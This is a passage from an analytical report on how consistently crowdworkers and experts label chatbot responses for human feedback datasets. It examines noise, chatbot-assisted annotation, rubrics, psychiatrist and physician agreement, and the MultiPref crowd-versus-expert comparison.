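If crowdworkers and researchers were equally accurate and erred independently, their 63% agreement would mean that each gave the wrong label about 25% of the time. That is well below the 39% of labels that Cleanlab flagged in the same dataset, HH-RLHF.

The summarization data also provide a rough test of whether contractors err independently. Where enough contractors had judged the same pair of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label of three, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors are independent and everyone, researchers included, is equally accurate, 72% agreement implies that each person is right 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher on 78% of comparisons. The observed 77% is close to that, so most of the disagreement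 on this task looks like noise. Summaries are a favourable case, though, because the judge can check them against the original post on the screen. The test also cannot detect mistakes that contractors and researchers share.

### Attention, pay, guidelines and knowledge

Some disagreement comes from people who don't read the responses they score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot responses, for people who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In one, the model had malfunctioned and repeated the prompt, and the same person scored this 47 one time and 1 another. The 47 is hard to explain unless the person hadn't read the response.

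Ghafouri and colleagues attributed only four of the 44 cases to confusion or inattention. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", a survey research term for answers people give when they have no opinion on the question. For example, one person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Even a careful person may have no view on how good a greeting is, but still has to enter a number. Leaving greetings out of the dataset would fix this, while paying more attention would not. The researchers classified the cases by their own reading and looked only at inconsistent scores, so we can't tell from their results how common either problem is. They also matched only the prompt, the response and the model, so the rest of the conversation may have differed between scores.

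Speed and pay are plausible causes of carelessness, but the evidence on them is indirect. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Among those given an estimated completion time for their tasks, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, want better conditions for these workers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. "Data worker" also covers jobs other than judging chatbot answers, such as rating search results. The survey is useful evidence of how the work feels to the workers, but it didn't measure their errors. As employers, Bai and colleagues had a similar impression, finding it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could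 pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where workers produced data much faster.

The evidence on guidelines is better. When the researchers in the summarization project judged pairs separately, they agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Either the discussion drew attention to things that one of them had missed, or it settled which qualities should count most. (Or one of them gave in, in which case the labels became more alike without becoming more accurate.)

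Written guidelines also help, but they leave gaps. Stiennon and colleagues gave contractors six qualities to consider, listed roughly in order of importance, with capturing the essence of the post first and accuracy third. One hard case was a post by a bride anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her worries but misstated one of them, and the other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four contractors chose the first and three the second. The order of the list favours the first summary, but contractors still had to judge how large an inaccuracy would outweigh a fuller account.

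Missing subject knowledge can cause errors without causing disagreement. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, although trying a link takes a few seconds, far less than checking the tenant's statute. In the survey of data workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training, which suggests that gaps in knowledge are common.

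### The form of the question

Developers can ask annotators to score each response or to choose between two. Many prefer comparisons because they expect people to find them easier. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, each with two responses. Annotators scored every response from 1 to 5 in one condition. In the other, the same annotators saw both responses together, chose the better one or neither, and said how large the difference was. Two annotators judged each item. All 33 annotators were computer science graduate students with an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant, so the results may not apply to paid crowdworkers.

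Comparisons were no more consistent than scores. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned each student's pair of scores into a preference and checked how often two students had the same one, counting "neither" as an option. The students agreed on 54% of items when the preferences came from scores and on 59% when they compared the responses directly. Kappa was nearly the same, at 0.38 and 0.40.

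Surprisingly, the preference implied by a student's scores matched the same student's direct choice on only 60% of items, hardly more than the 59% match between two different students, though the gap in kappa was wider (0.50 against 0.40). The items that caused the most disagreement in scoring and in direct comparison overlapped by only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the annotators than on the items, and that scores and comparisons may measure somewhat different things.

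The study alone cannot establish this, because no student answered questions in the same format twice. Inconsistency from one session to the next would also make people contradict their earlier answers, and their disagreements would fall on different items each time. Repeating one format would have shown how much of the change was ordinary occasion noise.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives clearer evidence that agreement depends on the question asked. Crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when asked about each separately. To give an overall preference, each person has to decide how much to mark down a helpful answer for being risky. Two people who agree on both qualities can still prefer different answers because they weigh them differently. Asking separately removes this source of disagreement from the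 labels, but the developer then has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

Small changes in wording can also change crowdworkers' ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues took three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the US scored how harmful various prompts were. On average, one rater in six gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters did this, but the average scores were almost identical (48 and 49) because the differences went in both directions. For two requests about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding more raters would even out the differences on the app prompts but would not close the gap between the reactor prompts. The raters may have had good reason to score the reactor prompts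 differently, since the milder one asks for a plan to maximise power output, which could seem a less malicious goal even though the danger is the same.

### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Crowdworkers can also pass the judgment to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave the first prominent estimate of how common this is. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, looked for signs of AI in their keystrokes and text, and estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. Summarising is an obvious task to give a chatbot, though, and they warned that the figure might not hold for other work.

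Later results depend heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They suspected AI use in over 80% of responses on Mechanical Turk and under 10% on Prolific, which recruits research participants. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so a good record evidently meant little on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, which they based largely on copying and pasting, and they also counted people who may only have used a chatbot to fix their grammar.

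The latest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), measured chatbot use directly from the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers matched the two by time and used a language model to identify conversations that had contributed to a study response. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1.0% involved such help, and the share did not detectably rise. Of the workers, 68% had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but the top 5% accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

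The problem extends beyond written answers to the kinds of answer that make up human feedback. Of the affected submissions, 53% involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved a subjective response such as a preference or an evaluation.

The 1% could be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services, which the study didn't cover. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since the sample included only regular ChatGPT users. For a developer, this average may matter less than how much of the data each worker supplies. In Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data at one stage. If one of them had taken every answer from a chatbot, about 4% of the labels would have been affected.

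Labels from a chatbot can raise agreement while making the dataset worse. Suppose that each crowdworker is right on 75% of comparisons and that their errors are independent. Two of them agree 62.5% of the time, and the majority of a very large crowd is always right. Now suppose that 40% of the labels secretly come from one chatbot, which is also right 75% of the time and gives everybody the same answer:

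- Agreement rises to 68.5%, because two people who both asked the chatbot always agree.
- The accuracy of a single label stays at 75%.
- The majority of a large crowd is now right only 75% of the time. Where the chatbot is wrong, 40% of the labels repeat its mistake and another 15% are the crowdworkers' own mistakes, which together outvote the correct labels.

If crowdworkers used a chatbot to answer, the developer would see agreement improve and might conclude that the workers had become more careful. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, chatbot use would have a negligible effect on a majority vote. At the rate Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, most of the judgments a developer paid for would come from the chatbot.

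Using different chatbots would reduce the problem only if they made different mistakes. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived labels from several small language models, based on how predictable the responses were to each model. Pairs of models mostly reached kappas above 0.8, about twice the students' figure, but the models agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. Today's models are far more capable, so the numbers are out of date, but high agreement between models still wouldn't show that their labels match people's.

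Some developers openly allow annotators to use AI. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected comparisons for training reward models, annotators could consult search engines and language models but could not rely entirely on a model. They had to check facts with a search engine, which can help catch a model's fabrications, such as an invented statute. The researchers still call the results human annotation, so a dataset with that label may contain judgments that a model influenced.

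### Screening, check questions and repeated items

A screening test tends to improve whatever it tests for. Stiennon and colleagues selected contractors for agreement with the researchers, and those contractors did agree with them. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether contractors could spot sensitive text. The contractors who passed agreed with each other slightly less than the unscreened group did, so there is no sign that this screening reduced noise. It may have improved the labels in other ways, since people who notice more problems in a response also have more to disagree about.

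Gold questions, hidden among the real tasks, test workers throughout the work. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, Scale AI used them to continually estimate each worker's reliability and discarded the data of those who did badly. Workers could not tell the gold questions from the real tasks at first, but the two began to look different as training changed the model's writing, so an observant worker could have learned when to be careful.

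Gold questions also need correct answers, and the official answer is sometimes wrong. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised when contractors preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries from the news sites. They looked at 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13, the reference summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. A developer who had used those summaries as gold answers would have penalised contractors who noticed these flaws and chose accordingly.

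Attention checks, such as "select disagree for the third option", now catch inattentive people but not those who use AI, because language models pass them easily. Other defences had mixed results in Xu and Malkin's experiments. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked not to use AI appeared to use it, but even without that request, fewer than five of another 50 did. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered answer quality. The risk of losing payment is little deterrent either. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that prohibited AI and had reached a payment decision, and those studies' researchers had paid for all 60.

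Repeating items measures each person's occasion noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% adds about 5% to the labelling cost. The method only works for people who label a few hundred items, and even then the result is imprecise. With 20 repeats, someone who agrees with their earlier choices 85% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 70% to 100%. This is precise enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to rank the others.

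### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report in their abstract that removing the less consistent raters from *PluriHarms* reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average scores by over 13 points out of 100. The details in their appendix support a smaller effect.

They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters from one half and compared their majority verdict with that of all raters. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 prompts would be that share of about 150. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changes about 11% of verdicts, and removing the consistent ones about 7%. Some of the changes may therefore come from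 using fewer raters. The 13 points are the gap between the average scores of the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by half as much.

Their definition of inconsistency is also debatable. *PluriHarms* has no repeat ratings of the same prompt, so Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within one theme / variance expected for random sets of that person's scores

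The measure assumes that a consistent rater gives similar scores to different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. But one of the self-harm prompts comes from someone who wants to know the risks in order to avoid them, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it should count as less harmful than the same question without that purpose. A rater who takes such differences into account gives more varied scores and so looks less consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave higher harm scores on average, which could mean that they had firmer standards or that they reacted to the topic and paid less attention to the request.

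Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model. In the summarization project, leaving out the contractors with the poorest agreement didn't improve the reward model. Leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse, although those labels were less useful than the confident ones. This fits the theory of random flips. However, those contractors had already passed a training stage, and the researchers had dismissed the worst performers along the way, so the result is little evidence of how filtering would work in an unscreened pool.

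## How consistent experts are

Developers who pay for experts expect them to know facts that crowdworkers miss, and may also expect professional training to have given them a common standard. Researchers can test whether experts share a standard by having several of them judge the same generated text independently. How much the experts agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

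The most detailed study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), is on mental health. The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as ADHD, psychosis and suicidal thoughts, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, and three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written them. The psychiatrists had a written description of every score on every factor, and they attended a 90-minute session where they practised on other responses and discussed their differences.

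| Factor | ICC for one rater | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
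| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

An ICC below 0.40 is poor by the guideline the researchers used, and every factor's ICC was well below that. The ICC over all factors together was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC for individual factors to between 0.223 and 0.556.

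The widest gap between two raters' averages was 1.69 points, on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a response explains an AI's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

The psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every topic, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues stress that they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. The study measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, so scores of 5, 4 and 4 give a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. The mean deviation was 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, but responses about hallucinations were marginally higher than all of these, at 0.602. The difference between suicide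 and ADHD is probably real (p = 0.02) but modest on a five-point scale.

Much of the disagreement about boundaries was level noise, because Rater C was much stricter than the others. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, and Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when raters use different parts of the scale. If one rater gave every response a 4, another a 3 and a third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they never disagreed about which response was better.

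Level noise, meaning differences in how strictly raters score, doesn't affect a developer who collects comparisons. The paper reports only the ICC for absolute agreement, which counts this noise as disagreement. Its averages and score distributions imply that the ICC for consistency, which ignores the noise, would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for boundaries. That is two or three times the published figure but still poor, so switching to comparisons would have removed the largest gap but left considerable disagreement.

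### Clinical philosophy or measurement error

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it avoided harm. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold response if it made the person close the chat. Rater C emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, whereas Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

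Jafari and colleagues conclude from this that the disagreement is principled and not measurement error. Rater B said that there is no objective test for a good response. If they are right, averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the three psychiatrists holds, and more calibration would only pressure them to conform.

The boundaries scores support this conclusion best. Rater C described a definite rule and applied it almost without exception, which a careless rater would not do. But the written scale may have contributed to the disagreement. A 2 meant that the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where appropriate. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI meets half of each description, so the psychiatrists had to choose which half counted.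 Two separate yes-or-no questions would probably have produced close agreement on both, leaving only the dispute over whether the missing disclaimer matters.

The harm scores fit the explanation less well. The paper takes Rater C's high scores to mean that this psychiatrist saw more danger in the responses, as part of a coherent, demanding approach. But on the written scale, a 5 meant no foreseeable harm. If Rater C followed the scale, they found the responses safer than the other raters did, but less adequate as care. A psychiatrist could hold both views, but that isn't how the paper describes Rater C.

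The study has three other limitations. Only one psychiatrist represented each clinical approach, so it is unclear whether a second safety-first psychiatrist would have scored like Rater A. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so their occasion noise is unknown, and some of the disagreement may come from a tired expert choosing a 3 over a 4. The raters were interviewed after scoring, so they may have come up with good reasons for scores they gave on impulse. Their scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which suggests that they often formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both.

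The psychiatrists also saw only one message and one reply, so they had to guess who had written the message. Rater B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people. A psychiatrist who pictures an isolated teenager and one who pictures an adult already in therapy could agree about what good care is and still score the same reply differently. A developer could supply some of the missing information by describing the user.

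Jafari and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. They also recommend having experts state their clinical approach before they start and keeping the labels from different approaches separate. With several psychiatrists per approach, this would test their explanation. If it is right, psychiatrists who share an approach should agree with each other more than with the rest.

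### A larger panel

Other experts in this field besides those three people also show low agreement. For *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts rate 18 Japanese-language counselling sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years' experience. Each session received eight to ten ratings on each of five scales. The researchers held no calibration exercise because they wanted separate professional judgments.

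On four of the scales, including empathy and overall quality, the ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 for one expert and between 0.79 and 0.84 for averaged ratings. The higher figures match what the standard formula gives for an average of all 15 experts. About nine experts rated a typical session, and for an average of that many the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76, still far higher than for one expert. Experts who agree poorly as individuals can therefore produce a fairly reproducible average if a developer hires enough of them. Jafari and colleagues ask whether that average is the right target.

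The fifth scale measured how well the counsellor responded to a client's arguments against changing. Its ICC was 0.03 for a single expert and 0.30 for the experts' average rating. The simulated clients were compliant and hardly argued, so the experts had little to rate. Their disagreement reflects the sessions more than the experts' competence or values.

### When both texts are good

Experts also struggle to agree when they have to choose between two good texts. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026), three mental health experts compared 30 pairs of feedback for therapists, generated from transcripts of their sessions. The same language model wrote both versions in each pair, one with passages from a therapy manual added to the prompt and one without. The experts could choose either version or neither. The average kappa between experts was 0.15 for which version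 was more actionable, which is slight agreement, and −0.02 for which was clearer, which is no better than chance.

When the experts scored versions individually, they rated both kinds highly. On a five-point scale, each kind averaged 4.62 for actionability, and the averages for clarity were 4.31 and 4.40. The researchers had chosen many of the pairs because their wording was the least similar, but different wording doesn't make one version better. If neither version were better, even careful experts would produce a kappa near zero. A developer who paid expert rates for these labels would still learn very little from them.

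Agreement was much higher in another part of the same paper, where two expert supervisors used a 60-item checklist to assess 10 transcripts of real therapy sessions and reached a kappa of 0.71. The items included whether the therapist reviewed the previous week's homework and whether the client took part in a role play. The people, the texts and the task all differed from the feedback comparison, so the higher agreement can't all be attributed to the checklist. Simplified scoring may also have raised the kappa. Supervisors could mark an item as done, wrongly omitted or rightly omitted, but the researchers counted "done" and "rightly omitted" as the same answer.

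### Medicine, office work and research proposals

Experts in other fields have reached higher agreement, mostly on tasks that are more clearly defined. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' judgments of whether a chatbot's response meets a particular criterion, such as asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. For *GDPval*, another OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts from 44 occupations to compare pieces of work from their own field, some by professionals and some by models, and say which was better. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

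Research proposals are harder to check, because nobody yet knows whether the research will work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between proposals for safety research. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers judgments of the novelty, feasibility and probability of research ideas from several sciences.

| Study | Judgment | Judges | Agreement |
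|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | Whether a response meets a medical criterion | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 77.5% of 29,511 cases unanimous |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | Which piece of work is better, with ties allowed | Three experts per model output | 70.8%, with a tie against a win counted as half |
| Baig and colleagues (TASTE) | Which safety research proposal is better | Experienced safety researchers | 77% (estimated), on 92 selected pairs |
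| *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* | Which research idea is better | Scientists | 61.0%, with ties removed |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the kappas and ICCs from mental health, and they aren't fully comparable with each other. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them answering at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36, lower than the 0.46 for the crowdworkers Ana and Ben, who agreed on only 73% of comparisons. Macro-F1, a stricter measure for HealthBench that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme. For GDPval, two experts choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would score 56% on the researchers' formula.

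The TASTE figure comes from a selected set of clear cases. The safety researchers first discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and then only labels given with strong confidence went into the benchmark. Both steps tend to raise agreement, as discussion did in the summarization project. They are sensible for a benchmark, which needs defensible answers, but two safety researchers judging an arbitrary pair of proposals alone would probably agree less often. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* estimated that reading and discussion took about 10 minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

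Scientists could share a standard and still agree only 61% of the time. If every pair has a correct choice and scientists err independently, 61% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. A model that learned that standard could then match individual scientists more often than they match each other. The researchers trained such models, and the one for biology predicted the experts' choices 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability.

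### What makes agreement more likely

Experts agree more when differences in quality are large. In GDPval, they agreed most when the work came from weaker models, which was easier to tell from a professional's. Chance explains part of this, since two judges who each marked a model as the loser at random 90% of the time would still agree 82% of the time. In HealthBench, physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same physicians' verdicts, which builds in some of this pattern, but the pattern was weaker and still present when they left the case in question out of the quality measure.

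As models improve, then, experts may agree less without becoming less careful, because fewer responses are obviously bad. Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the text, so a figure measured on an older model's responses may not hold for a newer model's. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians applied yes-or-no criteria to responses from 23 model runs to the same 250 Chinese medical cases. Agreement was low (a macro-F1 under 0.6) in about 5–7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Jafari and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5's responses divided the psychiatrists most on boundaries.

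Experts also agree more when they have enough information. HealthBench uses tags, agreed on by other physicians, to separate questions with missing context or ambiguous phrasing from questions that medicine has not settled. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or ambiguous information, but on only 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. One possible reason is that two doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis can still agree that a response should admit the uncertainty, whereas doctors who don't know the patient's age or medication each have to make their own assumptions, as Rater B did. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better prompts.

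Concrete criteria seem to reduce differences in strictness. Differences in how readily physicians marked criteria as met accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench labels, and discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the disagreement rate. This contrasts sharply with Rater C, although a yes-or-no answer also leaves less room for severity than a five-point scale. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explained as pattern and occasion noise. This is too high, because it includes real differences in whether responses met a criterion. The rate at which two physicians disagreed about the same case suggests that disagreement made up a little over 60% of the variation.

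The evidence that experts agree more on checkable answers is less direct. HealthBench criteria worded as value judgments produced slightly more disagreement than factual or procedural ones, but wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. The psychiatrists agreed no better on correctness than on empathy, perhaps because most responses were largely correct and differed little. Clinicians also disagree when no chatbot is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though clinicians could interview the patient. Expertise can produce agreement on a fact only if experts can check it from the material provided.

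### How rubrics raise agreement

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached. It can improve labels by drawing experts' attention to things they would otherwise miss. It can also raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easier one.

The two housing lawyers disagreed about the answer to the tenant because one valued its advice to see a lawyer and the other doubted that she could afford one. Suppose they instead had to check whether the response recommends professional help, as one item on a rubric. Both would say yes, and the data would no longer show their disagreement, even though they still disagree about whether the advice is useful. Whoever wrote the rubric decided that a referral earns a point, and the lawyers would only confirm that the response contains one.

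Agreement can even rise while accuracy falls. Say that two experts working freely each choose the better response 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree on 68% of comparisons. A developer then gives them a rubric that is easy to apply but leaves out whether cited statutes exist, so that the response it favours is the better one only 75% of the time. Each expert applies it correctly in 95% of comparisons:

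- Agreement rises to 0.95² + 0.05², or about 91%.
- Accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 73%.

Hiring more experts would make the rubric judgments worse relative to the free ones. A majority of three experts is right about 90% of the time when they work freely but about 75% when they use the rubric, because the rubric's omission replaces their independent errors with a shared bias.

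A rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. The psychiatrists disagreed even though they had detailed descriptions for every score. In HealthBench, differences between criteria explained only about 4–7% of the variation in disagreement among physicians, so rewriting the worst criteria would remove little of the disagreement.

To find out whether a rubric has improved the labels, a developer therefore has to compare them with something that doesn't depend on the rubric. For the tenant's question, the developer could look up the statute, or ask housing lawyers who have never seen the rubric which response they would let a client rely on.

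## The same texts judged by crowdworkers and experts

A fair comparison of crowdworkers and experts needs both groups to judge the same texts. Few public datasets allow this, because most use one kind of annotator or don't record who gave which label.

MultiPref is unusual because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its comparisons, with ties allowed. It contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models, mostly to requests from real users. Jha (2026) used these labels in *Whose Gold?* to measure what changes when a developer switches from one group of judges to the other.

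### How often the pools pick opposite winners

The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons, so half the dataset has no expert verdict unless the researcher adopts a rule for resolving disagreements. Jha's main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, usually because one pair called a tie and the other didn't. On 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, both experts preferred one response and both crowdworkers preferred the other.

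Jha calls 9.2% a floor because comparisons with two unanimous pairs are probably the easier ones. If larger panels judged the remaining comparisons, the two pools might well pick opposite winners more often. With only two people per pool, though, the figure for the whole dataset depends on how the researcher counts a split pair:

| How a split pair counts | Labels differ | Winner reverses | Models that change rank |
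|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the analysis | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| As a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| As B if either person chose B, otherwise as a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| As A if either person chose A, otherwise as a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| As A if either person chose A, otherwise as B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

The lowest figure, 2.5%, comes from the same 265 or so comparisons as the 9.2%, but Jha divides them by all 10,461 comparisons. If split pairs count as ties, the winner can reverse only where both pairs are unanimous. The highest figure is inflated by cases where three of the four people agreed. If one expert chose A, and the other expert and both crowdworkers chose B, the last rule in the table records A for the experts and B for the crowdworkers, which counts as a reversal. MultiPref's annotators chose B almost twice as often as A, so rules that favour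 A create many such cases.

Even the 9.2% doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. If all four people came from one pool, each was right 80% of the time independently of the others, and nobody called a tie, both pairs would be unanimous with probability (0.8² + 0.2²)², or 46%. They would be unanimous for opposite responses with probability 2 × 0.8² × 0.2², or 5%. The winner would therefore reverse in about 11% of the unanimous cases without any difference between the pairs. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which lowers this figure, but probably not to zero. A good control would be to regroup the same four people into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and count the reversals again. Jha reports no such control, so it is unclear how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise.

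Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, adds to the doubt. It is a set of test questions for chatbots, and its creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same responses. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group was made up of ordinary crowdworkers, yet they picked opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's two pools did.

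The contrast between crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref may also be small. The paper describes its experts as expert crowdworkers, and many of the prompts need no expertise, such as whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why MultiPref's annotators disagree, without separating the two pools. The researchers coded a sample of disagreements by hand and allowed several causes for each. Response length played a part in 38%, formatting and ambiguous prompts in 20% each, and errors in the responses in only 14%. Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from the texts, so they may have missed an annotator's actual reason. If they are roughly right, a professional qualification would settle few of the disagreements.

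### Why the ranking of six models stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models in each dataset by how often they won, once with each pool's labels. The order was identical in both datasets. (One rule in the table above does change MultiPref's ranking, but its mirror image doesn't, so Jha attributes the change to the surplus of B labels.)

A leaderboard averages thousands of judgments for each model, so many differences between crowdworkers and experts cancel out. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The top two models were 11.1 points apart and very unlikely to swap, but another pair of neighbours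 was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping.

With more models on the leaderboard, the gaps shrink. Let s be the chance that two neighbours swap, and treat each pair of neighbours as independent. For K models, then,

P(at least one swap) = 1 − (1 − s)^(K − 1)

Jha spread the models evenly over the 20 points between MultiPref's best and worst:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that two neighbours swap | Chance of at least one swap |
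|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | about 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | about 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | about 34% | over 99.9% |

To check the method, Jha repeatedly resampled MultiPref's comparisons, and the ranking changed 28% of the time, which matches the first row. The match looks like a coincidence, because the six real models aren't evenly spaced. One pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, and the same calculation with the real gaps gives about a 60% chance that the ranking changes, so the exact probabilities are doubtful.

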